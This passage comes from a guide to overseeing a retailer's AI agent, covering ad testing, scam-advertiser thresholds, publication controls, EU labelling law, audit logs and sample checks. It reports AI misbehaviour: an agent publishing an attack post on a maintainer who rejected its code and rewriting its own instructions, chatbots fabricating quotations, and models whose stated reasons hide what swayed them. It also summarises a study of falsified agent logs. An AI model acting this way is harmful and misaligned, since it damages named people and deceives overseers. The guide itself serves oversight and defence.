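To measure a campaign's effect on orders, the retailer can copy eBay's regional test, which needs no help from the platform. The retailer turns off the campaign in a third of its regions for four weeks and compares orders there with orders elsewhere. The internal auditor should choose the regions at random and calculate the results, because the marketing manager might unintentionally keep the campaign running in the best regions. If the platform offers its own experiment, the retailer can use that too, as long as the retailer counts purchases from its own records.

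If the advertisements do work, the test costs the retailer some sales in the regions where it turned them off. But a campaign of $4,000 a day costs $1.46 million a year, and a month of somewhat lower sales in a third of the country is a modest price for finding out whether to keep the campaign.

### Thresholds for removing scam advertisers

Platforms also decide which other advertisers to allow, and their mistakes harm some people more than others. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a November 2025 report on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95 percent certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win an auction. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before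 Meta blocked it, and some large spenders could collect more than 500.

A short calculation shows what a 95 percent threshold implies. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraud, *H* the harm from leaving a fraud in place, and *W* the cost of banning an honest business. A ban is worth it when

*p·H* > (1 − *p*)·*W*.

At *p* = 0.95 the two sides are equal if *W* is 19 times *H*, so the threshold makes sense only if a wrongful ban does at least 19 times as much harm as a fraudster who stays. That is hard to believe if *H* includes the savings lost by people who click the ads. It is more plausible if *H* covers only Meta's own costs, because Meta loses revenue from every ban while its users bear most of the losses from fraud. Reuters doesn't report that anyone at Meta made this calculation.

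The documents show that Meta weighed revenue against enforcement. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. Meta earned around $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements with the higher legal risk. Fortune (2025) describes the 0.15 percent as the most Meta was willing to forgo.

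Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave "a selective view". He called their estimate that 10.1 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned advertisements "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58 percent in 18 months. The higher charges were meant to make suspects less competitive, and in tests, scam reports fell and revenue declined slightly after Meta introduced them.

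A second Reuters report, from December 2025, suggests Meta could have removed more. A team that targeted fraud from China cut banned advertisements from 19 to 9 percent of Meta's Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered Meta to disband it.

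The same conflict arises when the retailer sets thresholds. If a customer reports that a car seat page looks wrong, someone has to decide how sure the retailer must be before taking it down. A sales manager loses sales whenever a page is removed, so she will want a lot of evidence. The product safety manager should set this threshold, because her job is to consider the child's safety.

### Unwanted placements

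An advertiser that lets a platform choose placements can end up with its ads beside material it would never have picked, or pay for worthless clicks. If the advertiser asks for cheap clicks, for example, the platform may find them in a game where children tap the screen by accident. Setting completed purchases as the goal makes the software less likely to choose such placements, but it doesn't prevent an advertisement for pushchairs from appearing next to a gruesome video.

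Exclusions are supposed to deal with that, but PPC Land reports that on 16 October 2025 Meta introduced a default that lets up to 5 percent of a budget go to each placement the advertiser has excluded. With four excluded placements and a $2,000 daily budget, up to $400 a day could go to those placements. The retailer should check this setting whenever the agent or an employee creates a campaign, because an agent that fills in only the required fields will leave the default in place.

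The retailer should also get a breakdown of spending by placement, as detailed as the platform will provide. Someone can then review the 20 most expensive placements each month, along with a few dozen others picked at random. If the platform won't disclose where a large part of the money went, the retailer can treat that part as spent on placements it would have refused, and ask whether the campaign is still worth its cost.

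### Terms to keep in the retailer's hands

The retailer can leave most bids and audiences to the platform, which has far more data about them. It should keep control of the settings that define success, limit damage, or could hurt someone.

| Term | The retailer's setting | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Margin after returns, with new customers counted separately | Marketing manager |
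| Daily budgets | $2,000 at Google and $1,000 at Meta, so at most $5,750 in a day | Finance director |
| Automatic pause | When the price of a thousand views doubles | Finance director |
| Test of caused sales | Twice a year, by region | Internal auditor |
| Excluded placements | A written list, with the 5 percent allowance off | Marketing manager |
| Health and safety wording | Only text that a person has approved | Product safety manager |
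| The agent's access token | Can move money between existing campaigns and pause them | Finance director, with IT |

If a platform can't restrict a token this narrowly, the agent should send its changes through a program the retailer controls, which holds the token and blocks any request outside those limits.

The approved wording is the condition most at risk as platforms begin to write advertisements themselves. The product safety manager may have approved "for children up to 18 kg", but the platform's software may shorten it to "for growing children" because more people click on that. The retailer should turn off automatic text for car seats and similar products, or advertise them in a separate campaign with fixed wording. Clicks may cost more, but parents will see the approved wording.

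## Publishing without reading every item first

The approved wording for a car seat also appears on the retailer's website, where the agent publishes 200 pages a day, most of them without anyone reading them first. The retailer therefore needs other ways to keep a wrong weight limit off the site, and a way to reach parents who saw one anyway.

### How a page differs from a payment

A spending limit can cap the loss from a wrong payment, but no limit in dollars contains the harm that a wrong page does. That harm depends on how many people see the mistake and act on it:

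people misled = (readers per hour) × (hours online) × (share who rely on the mistake).

If 40 people an hour open the car seat page and one in a hundred relies on its weight limit, the mistake will probably mislead nobody in the first hour, but about 29 people over three days. The cap of 50 pages an hour limits the number of bad pages, but not how long each one stays up.

Taking the page down ends the harm only on the retailer's own site. Search engines, archives and the marketplaces that receive the retailer's product data may already have copies. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* points out that an archived copy of a faulty article stayed online after the technology site Ars Technica withdrew it in February 2026.

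### Sorting the day's pages

The retailer sorts its pages by what a mistake on them could do.

| Class | Pages a day | What happens before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Product page from a checked record | 150 | The system fills an approved template and compares every figure with the record |
| Buying guide | 38 | Automatic checks, then a wait of two working hours |
| Any page with a health or safety claim | 10 | The product safety manager approves the exact text |
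| Any page that names a real person or a competitor | 2 | The content manager approves the exact text |
| Terms of sale, statements about accidents, political comment | 0 | The agent may not write these |

Each page follows the strictest rule that applies to any sentence on it. For example, a pushchair guide that mentions whether a newborn can sleep in the seat goes to the product safety manager. The two pages that name people or competitors raise the day's approval requests from about 15 to about 17.

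The agent shouldn't sort the pages itself, because a page it misclassified would skip the right check. The publishing system can sort most pages by product category, so that every page about car seats, cots or medicines counts as a safety page whatever its wording.

That still leaves claims about ordinary products, such as the pillow whose description promises relief from a stiff neck. A word list would catch "pain" but might miss "wake up feeling twenty again". A second AI model can look for such claims, but it will miss some. If 4 of the day's 10 claims are about ordinary products and the model misses one in ten of those, an unreviewed claim goes out every two or three days, or about 146 times a year. If the model also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 190 pages, the product safety manager gets about 4 extra pages a day, which take her 40 minutes. The retailer should probably accept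 those false alarms, and even a few more, to miss fewer claims.

### Templates tied to checked data

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has for years published stories without anyone reading them first, with few known disasters. In July 2014 it began using software from Automated Insights to write short reports on company earnings from data supplied by Zacks Investment Research. According to Poynter (2014), AP planned to have people check the stories at first and to publish them without human review by the end of the year. Later in July, its managing editor, Lou Ferrara, told Poynter that "the tap isn't fully open yet" and that people had checked every story so far.

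By January 2015 the software was producing more than 3,000 stories a quarter, ten times what AP's staff had written before (White, *Automated earnings stories multiply*). Output reached 4,700 stories in the first quarter of 2018 (IR Impact, *How automated financial news is changing quarterly earnings coverage*, 2018).

The template leaves the software very little to decide. In a later Associated Press story, Netflix had earned $2.11 a share and analysts had expected an average of $2.20, so the software printed a sentence saying that the results had missed Wall Street's expectations. People had written both that sentence and the condition for using it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, AP's editors ratified the template and the data source once, and the software implements their decision thousands of times.

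Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, told White that testing had found "a fair number of errors". She said that after AP and its partners fixed the causes, almost all the remaining mistakes came from a wrong number entered at the start, and that there were far fewer mistakes than when reporters wrote the stories by hand. She gave no error rates and was judging her own project after half a year, so her account is encouraging but not strong evidence.

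In July 2015 an automated AP story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71 percent since January. The shares had more than doubled, as Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out, but Netflix had just split each one into seven. When a share rises to 2.03 times its old price and then splits into seven, each new share is worth 29 percent of the old price, which looks like a 71 percent fall. Ferrara said that day that AP didn't yet know the cause of the error, according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, and CNBC had already picked up a version of the story.

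AP had decided which stories could be published without review, but it apparently had no rule for when the system must hold a story back and no one assigned to check the held stories. Such a rule might hold any story in which a share price has moved by more than 50%. It would have held the correct version of this story too, since the shares had doubled, but an editor could have cleared that in a minute.

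The Los Angeles Times had a similar gap in June 2017, when its earthquake software announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. The software relied on alerts from the US Geological Survey, which had sent this one by mistake while correcting its historical records. The newspaper had in effect given the agency the right to publish under the newspaper's name. The alert was dated 2025, eight years in the future, so a simple date check would have stopped it.

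Both failures came from bad inputs, and the retailer's product pages have the same weakness. A range check on each figure would hold back a car seat page that gives a weight limit of 180 kg, but it would pass one that gives 28 kg instead of 18, because some seats do carry 28 kg. Only somebody comparing the record with the manufacturer's label will catch that error, so the retailer should focus on checking the record once when the product arrives, before the template copies the figure onto every page that uses it.

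### Checks on text the agent writes itself

Most sentences in a buying guide have no record to check them against. The technology site CNET learned how much this matters in 2023, when outsiders found mistakes in articles it had used AI to write, mostly about personal finance. It reviewed all 77 and corrected 41. One article gave the interest earned in a year on $10,000 at 3 percent as $10,300 instead of $300. Readers hadn't known AI was involved until the site Futurism revealed it, according to Popular Science's *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists*.

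CNET's editor-in-chief said that a human editor had reviewed each article before publication. But an editor who approves an article about interest without calculating the interest has little more than formal authority. CNET should have given the right to approve articles to someone with the time and the duty to check the figures.

The retailer can spare its content manager some of this work by having ordinary code do the calculations and the agent write the text that surrounds the results. Prices should come from the price system each time the page loads, because "under $50" in a guide becomes false when the price rises to $55. Promises such as "lifetime guarantee" should come from a list of approved sentences. If a check can't run, the system should hold the page.

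#### Named people

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free charting program matplotlib, turned down code from an account called crabby-rathbun, which seemed to belong to an AI agent. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, according to Willison (2026). 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* recounts that the post named him and accused him of "gatekeeping".

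He thought it equally possible that a person had told the agent to attack him or that the agent had done so on its own, based on standing instructions that it could rewrite itself. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mainly where people had read its post but not his.

An anonymous person later claimed to have run the agent as a social experiment. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on the Longterm Wiki, this operator had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The isolation did not protect the people the agent wrote about. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

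Several decision rights here were missing or misplaced. Nobody had to approve a post about a named person, the agent could change its own instructions, and the only person who could stop it was publicly anonymous and so answered to nobody. The retailer's matrix already forbids the agent to change its limits, and it should also forbid changes to its standing instructions. Requiring approval for posts about named people would also add little work, because a shop rarely needs to write about anybody. The publishing system should apply that rule to replies, reviews and comments as well, since an agent that can't publish a page about an angry customer might still answer her in public.

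#### Quotations

Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh and quoted him at length, but he had never written the words. He guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up when it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI tools. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

Under Ars Technica's *AI policy*, people write its stories and make every editorial decision. A person was nominally in charge of the faulty story too, but it seems that nobody other than the reporter had the job of comparing each quotation with its source. Software can do this comparison well. If the retailer's agent quotes a customer's review in a guide, the publishing system can search the review database for those exact words and hold the guide if it doesn't find them.

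### Delayed and limited release

Delaying publication gives people a chance to catch mistakes before readers see them. The content manager already gets a daily list of new guides. If the list reaches her two working hours before the guides go out, she can hold any that look odd. If she does nothing, they go out under the standing rule that already covers them. If nobody looks at a page during the delay, any mistake in it will still be published, just later.

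Limited release means showing something new to a few readers, or using it on a few pages, before extending it. It suits changes that affect many pages at once. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler in public replies. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code that fed Grok its instructions. It said the change had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. Whoever could make that change could alter every reply at once, so the right to make it should have depended on a second person's approval and a trial on a few replies.

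The retailer's equivalent is a new template or new writing instructions for the agent. The retailer should try either change on five pages for a day and have the content manager read all five. At its normal pace, the agent publishes about 133 pages in 16 hours, so a mistake in the template or instructions could leave many pages to correct.

Limited release can easily miss a mistake in a single guide. Suppose one reader in 200 reports a mistake. If 1,000 people read the guide, at least one of them will almost certainly report it. If the retailer shows it to only 50, the chance of a report is about 22 percent. Limiting the audience protects readers, but it also leaves fewer people to notice the mistake. An employee still has to read the guide during the trial, because a lack of complaints from 50 readers is weak evidence that it is correct.

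### Withdrawal and correction

Before publishing anything, the retailer should know how to withdraw it from every place it will appear. In December 2024, an Apple feature that used AI to summarise phone notifications falsely reported under the BBC's name that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC complained, but it could not correct the alert or prevent another. Apple suspended the feature for news apps about a month later. Apple's software controlled what appeared under the BBC's name, but the BBC should have kept the right to approve or withdraw it.

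Marketplaces and advertising platforms can rewrite the retailer's descriptions in the same way. The retailer should find out who can remove a text from each one and how long removal takes.

On the retailer's own site, anybody in customer service should be able to take down a safety page, while only the product safety manager can put it back. The calculation for banning fraudulent advertisers works here too, and it suggests that she should require very little evidence for a removal. Suppose removing a correct page for two hours costs $40 in lost profit, and leaving a wrong weight limit up for those two hours does $4,000 of expected harm. If *p* is the chance that the page is wrong, removal is worth it when

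*p* × $4,000 > (1 − *p*) × $40,

which means when *p* is above about 1 percent. One plausible complaint from a customer is enough.

After a removal, the retailer would then:

1. find every other page that used the same template or the same record
2. ask marketplaces, advertising platforms and search engines to replace their copies
3. write to everyone who bought the product while the mistake was online
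4. put up a corrected page with a dated note of what was wrong

The third step does the most good, and shops have an advantage over newspapers because they know who their customers are. If the wrong limit was up from Monday at 9:00 until Wednesday at 15:00 and 30 people bought the seat in that time, the retailer can email all 30, provided it has kept each version of the page and the times it was up. It can't reach people who read the page and then used a seat bought elsewhere. The dated note is mainly for them, because a silent edit would leave them with no way to learn that the figure they remember was wrong.

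### Newsroom rules

News organisations that let AI write free text generally have a person read the result. Under rules the Associated Press (AP) revised in July 2026, its journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription, headlines and summaries, but a journalist must review everything it produces (MediaPost, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines*, 2026). In its earlier *Updates to generative AI standards*, AP required journalists to edit AI summaries and headlines as necessary and promised to tell readers when it used AI for translation.

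AP's review rule is probably aimed at generative AI, which may write a new sentence every time. That would make the rule consistent with 4,700 unread earnings stories a quarter, because a template produces only sentences that people have already approved. The retailer's classes follow the same division, except that it publishes 38 AI-written buying guides a day that nobody has to read in full. A newsroom under AP's rules couldn't do that, and the retailer should do it only for subjects where the worst result is that a customer buys an unsuitable product, such as the wrong pushchair.

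### When EU law requires a label

If the retailer sells in the EU, some of its pages may need a visible label. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public "on matters of public interest". The same paragraph has a separate rule for deepfakes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act this year, did not change that date (Ravia and Hammer, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* explains that a later date, 2 December 2026, applies only to the machine-readable marking of AI output, and only for systems that were on the market before August. Fines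 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets public interest broadly to include public health, consumer safety and environmental protection as well as politics. Advertisements and product descriptions fall outside the labelling duty unless they make claims about things like health, consumer safety or sustainability. A product page for a mug therefore needs no label, but one that states a car seat's weight limit probably does, unless an exception applies. Buying guides are harder to classify. A guide to car seat safety clearly informs the public about consumer safety, but advice on which pushchair fits a small flat is hardly a matter for public debate.

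Sustainability claims are easy to miss because the retailer's safety class doesn't cover them. If 20 product pages a day mention recycled material, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a person more than three hours. Adding a label to the template instead takes almost no work, but it doesn't make a false claim about recycling lawful.

#### The exception for human review

A company must label the text unless it has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

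The Commission uses "human review" to mean that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks its facts. It uses "editorial control" to mean that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that control in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, a quick approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't count. CNET's reviews might have failed this test, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per page would struggle to pass it.

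Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. For the retailer, this is normally the company itself. The Commission wants readers to be able to find the company's identity and contact details easily, for example in the website's terms and conditions. Ecovis' *AI made it?* advises companies to document both the review and the editorial responsibility, at least for investor and sustainability reports.

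If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. The product safety manager's approval covers only the exact text, so the retailer's system would detect such a change. An AI translation of the approved page needs its own review by someone who can read the language.

#### Does approving a template count as review?

Suppose the product safety manager approves a template for car seat pages on Monday, and the agent publishes 60 pages from it by Friday. On the strict reading, nobody has reviewed those pages, because the Commission's definition concerns the substance of the content, which didn't exist on Monday. An approved template looks rather like an editorial policy, which is not enough by itself. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* is similarly strict and stresses that review must be substantive.

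The looser reading rests on the Act's wording, which requires that the content has undergone "a process" of review or control. A process can cover many texts at once, and the Act lists editorial control as an alternative to human review. If one person has read every sentence a template can produce and another has checked every figure that goes into it, people have examined all of the substance, though in a different order.

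This argument is persuasive for some templates and not for others. A template with twelve fixed sentences and three optional ones can produce only eight versions, and the product safety manager can read them all in an afternoon. If ordinary code then inserts the checked weight limit, no AI changes the text after she approves it. If people also wrote every sentence, it is doubtful that the duty applies at all. But if the template contains an instruction such as "describe the main safety features in a friendly tone", nobody can read everything it might produce, so her approval covers the page's layout but not the text the AI writes.

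A court may not accept the looser reading for text that AI writes freely. The strict reading adds little work for the retailer, because its product safety manager already spends about 100 minutes a day on the 10 pages that make health or safety claims. It would add much more for a large publisher. At three minutes each, AP's 4,700 earnings stories would take 235 hours a quarter to review. Since 2014, AP has put a note at the end of these stories telling readers that software wrote them. If Article 50(4) covers such stories, a publisher can publish them unread if it labels them, but the label would have to be clear from the moment a reader first sees the story.

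## Keeping records and checking samples afterwards

Most of the agent's payments and pages go out before anyone checks them, so the retailer has to find many of the mistakes later. To do this, it needs an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what the agent did, under whose authority and based on what information. Someone also has to read it. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails didn't help because nobody read them.

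### One entry in the audit trail

Suppose the agent orders cushion covers at 10:02 on 6 October. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | buying-agent-02 | Purchasing system, from the agent's own login |
| Model and instructions | Vendor's model 4.2, instructions version 31 | IT's installation records |
| Mandate | M-17, signed by the finance director on 1 September, expires 30 November | Purchasing system |
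| Information seen | Stock record (600 covers, 40 sold a week) and a saved copy of the supplier's web page | A logging program between the agent and its tools |
| Action | Order 180 covers at $5, $900 in total, payable to the supplier's verified account | Purchasing system |
| Approval | No person; allowed by the standing rule for reorders, version 6 | Purchasing system |
| Result | Paid at 10:02; 180 covers arrived on 13 October | Payment provider and warehouse |
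| Stated reason | "Stock is low ahead of the holidays" | The agent |

The agent writes only the last row, and that row is wrong, because 600 covers are enough for 15 weeks. An auditor can spot the error only because the entry also includes the stock record. The logging program has to save the web page itself, since the page at a link may change by next week. The delivery is recorded in a later entry with the same order number, so nobody has to edit the original.

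For a published page, the record gives the exact text as the action, and the result includes when the page went up and came down. The retailer needs those times if it has to warn buyers about a mistake.

Published lists of what to record largely agree with this one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), for example, includes the instruction behind an action, each tool's inputs and outputs, and the rule that allowed the action. Gong adds whether the seller delivered the service. A draft from the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, sets a minimum of seven fields, including the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the action requested and the decision on it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum doesn't include details such as the recipient. A log could meet it with "payment, allowed" and leave out the payee and the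 amount.

Recording all this needn't slow the agent much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which checking each action beforehand and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. At that rate, the retailer's 400 daily actions would take about three seconds longer in total.

### Why the agent needs its own login

The quickest way to connect an agent to an account is to give it an employee's password. The log then lists the agent's orders under the employee's name, so she can blame the agent for her own bad order, or the company can blame her for one she didn't place. IT also can't lock out the agent without locking her out.

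NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards institute, warns that sharing credentials creates accountability gaps. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. A permanent API key, the long password that one program uses to call another, isn't enough to prove identity, because anyone who copies it can use it.

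The retailer should therefore give each running copy of every agent and sub-agent its own login. If an advertising platform allows only one login per company, the retailer's own program that passes on the agents' changes can record which agent each change came from.

NIST is still working out how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action back to a person's authorisation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked both questions in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

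### What a hash chain can show

Many logs protect their entries with a hash chain. A hash, like the digest that ties an approval to one payment, changes whenever the text does. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later changes $900 to $90 in the cushion order, the order's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, they would have to alter every later entry too.

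Somebody who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash in seconds. The retailer should therefore send the latest hash to an outsider every evening, perhaps its external accountant. If anyone rewrites Tuesday's entries on Thursday, the new chain won't match the hash the accountant received on Tuesday.

A hash chain protects only what reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a hash-chained log, expressly excludes completeness from its goals. An entry can also be false when it is written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the software that ran a coding agent so that it falsified its own log. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a separate program that recorded the traffic between the software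 and the model exposed every falsification.

Logs can be missing entries even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool request per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the requests nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it dropped replies for this or one other reason, and the logs still looked complete.

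Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues tested logs with one careful alteration and logs with none. Three people read each log, and their majority vote flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the clean ones. The AI model that best told them apart flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the clean ones.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the percentages may not carry over to purchasing, but the underlying problem does. If the agent could make a forbidden payment that appears in no record except its own, checking its log cannot establish that it made none.

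### Comparing the log with other records

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's log with records that the agent cannot write.

| In the agent's log | Independent record | What a mismatch might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Bank and card statements | The agent paid outside the logged route, or somebody else used its card |
| Orders | Supplier invoices and warehouse receipts | The retailer paid for goods that never came |
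| Advertising budgets | Platform invoices | The platform charged more than the agent intended |
| Published pages | Copies that a separate program takes from the website every hour | Somebody changed a page after its approval |
| Emails to suppliers | Log of the outgoing mail server | The agent made a promise that nobody knows about |

The comparison has to run in both directions. If Tuesday's log lists 200 payments and the bank statement lists 202, checking each payment on the statement against the log finds the two that the log lacks. Checking each logged payment against the statement finds any that the agent recorded but the bank never made. Comparing only the day's totals isn't enough, because a $50 payment missing from the log and another $50 payment missing from the statement cancel out.

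Software can match all 73,000 payments a year by order number, so people only have to check the exceptions. Many of these will be harmless, such as a refund or an advertising charge that arrives two days late. If 2 percent of payments need a person to check them and each takes ten minutes, somebody in finance, not the buyer, spends 40 minutes a day on this.

Zhao suggests deciding in advance what would prove a claim about an agent, including the exact rule, the period, the records and who writes them. The retailer might claim that the buyer approved every new supplier in October before the agent paid it. To check this, the auditor lists the new payees on the bank statement and looks for each approval in the purchasing system.

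- If the statement shows a payment and the complete approval log holds no approval for it, the claim is false, however many other payments were in order.
- If the purchasing system lost its records for that hour, the auditor can't decide about that payment. She should report the lost records as a fault in their own right.
- The claim holds only if she can match every new payee to an earlier approval, and only if the agent has no way to pay that bypasses the accounts she examined.

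An "OK, go ahead" message in the agent's chat window doesn't count as an approval here, because the agent's own software recorded it. The IETF draft similarly requires a separate authorisation system to confirm what a user clicks on the agent's screen. Google's signed mandates can provide independent evidence for purchases that use its protocol.

### Why the agent's reasons are weak evidence

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. This can save an investigator hours. For example, if the agent wrote that a supplier's page announced a price rise, the investigator knows which page to read first.

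But a model's explanation can leave out what changed its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are old now, and a newer one may do better or worse, but the retailer has no simple way to tell how faithful its own agent's explanations are.

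Asking a second AI model to investigate may not help either. Dai and colleagues asked AI models to quote their evidence for what an agent had done and to mark which quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of such quotations by 18 to 55 percentage points.

The better test is to run the decision again several times. IT restores the same model, instructions and stock record in a test account with no access to money, and gives the agent the supplier's web page in half of the runs. If the agent orders cushion covers in 18 of 20 runs with the page and in 2 of 20 without it, the page very probably caused the order. A single pair of runs wouldn't show this, because the agent may decide differently each time. The test is possible only if the log recorded the exact versions of the model, instructions and stock record, and the vendor still offers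 that model, so the retailer should ask the vendor how long it keeps old models available.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the system. According to Zhao, the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

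The listed uses include screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Ordering packaging and describing mugs aren't among them, so these articles probably don't cover the retailer's agent. That could change if the agent began deciding which customers may pay in instalments.

Rules for trading records are more specific than the AI Act, which, as Zhao notes, doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim. Under the EU's RTS 6, a high-frequency trading firm must record each order in a set format immediately after submitting it, and keep the record for five years. US brokers must store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail that lets an examiner recreate the original.

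Six months would be too short for some of the retailer's records. Under the EU's new product liability directive, an injured person can generally bring a claim up to ten years after the product reached the market. The retailer should keep each version of a car seat page, and the approval behind it, for at least that long. It can delete the saved web pages behind a $50 tape order much sooner, if tax and accounting rules allow. Logs may also contain customers' names and messages, which is a reason not to keep everything forever.

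### How much a sample can show

Reconciliation can confirm that the retailer paid for 180 cushion covers and received them, but not that it needed them or that a pushchair guide gives good advice. A person has to judge these things, and can do so for only a small share of the agent's work.

In sampling review, the internal auditor should pick items at random after they have gone out. She should pick pages from the publishing system's list rather than the agent's log, because a page missing from the log could never be picked.

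Suppose she reads 300 random pages in a month and finds no serious error. If a share *p* of all pages is faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is

(1 − *p*)^300.

At *p* = 1 percent, this is about 5 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, she can rule out an error rate above about 1 percent, but up to 60 of the month's 6,000 pages could still be seriously wrong. She can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean pages.

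| What the auditor finds | Error rate could be as high as | Faulty pages in 6,000 | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 300 pages | 1% | 60 | 25 hours |
| One error in 300 pages | 1.6% | About 95 | 25 hours |
| No errors in 300, but she notices only 60% of them | 1.7% | About 100 | 25 hours |
| No errors in 3,000 pages | 0.1% | 6 | 250 hours |

Showing that fewer than one page in a thousand is faulty therefore takes more work than one full-time person can do. For this month's 6,000 pages alone, about 2,400 clean ones are enough, because they make up so much of the total. A retailer that reads 300 pages and finds no faults can claim only about 99 percent accuracy. If it claims 99.9 percent, the true fault rate could be ten times what it says.

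#### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Checking a sample can also alert people to a problem, but slowly. If the agent publishes 200 pages a day and 2 percent are faulty, it publishes 4 faulty pages a day. A 5 percent sample covers 10 pages a day and will include a faulty page once every 5 days on average. By then the agent will have published about 20 faulty pages.

There is a 13 percent chance that the first 100 sampled pages are all fine, in which case ten days have passed and about 40 faulty pages are online. If the auditor notices only 60 percent of the faults in the pages she reads, the average wait to find the first one rises from 5 days to more than 8.

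However rare the fault is, the first faulty page she reads is on average the twentieth published, because each has a 1 in 20 chance of entering the sample. If only one page in a thousand has the fault, she waits 100 days on average instead of 5. The exception is a fault in a template. If it affects all 200 of a day's pages, she will find it that day whichever pages she samples.

#### When to add risk-weighted checks

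The retailer can therefore ask, for each kind of fault, whether it could tolerate 20 of them. Listing 20 mugs in the wrong colour would be a nuisance, but 20 wrong weight limits would be unacceptable. No affordable sample would prevent them, so the product safety manager has to keep approving pages that state weight limits before publication.

The auditor should check some items more often than others. She might review the first five pages after any change of model or instructions, every guide that draws a complaint, and every payment between $900 and $1,000, since split purchases are likely to fall in that range. For payments in general, she can make the chance of selection proportional to the amount, so that a $900 order is 18 times as likely to be checked as a $50 one.

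These checks should be in addition to the random sample. If she replaced half of her 300 random pages with risky ones, the remaining 150 could rule out only error rates above 2 percent. A random sample also finds faults that nobody thought to put on the list of risks. She also has to keep the two sets of results separate. If she finds 3 faults in 300 random pages and 9 in 60 risky ones, her best estimate for the whole site is still 1 percent, but pooling the results would give 3.3 percent, more than three times as high.

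Buying guides are probably the best place to start, since only a reader can judge their advice. Reading half of the day's 38 guides would take 95 minutes, and the auditor would find a recurring fault after about two bad guides instead of twenty.

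## Widening or withdrawing the agent's authority on the evidence

If a month of samples turns up nothing serious, the marketing manager will probably ask the finance director to raise the agent's limits. A clean month is some evidence that the agent can handle more. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agent did that month and whether the same model will do the work next month.

### Four stages

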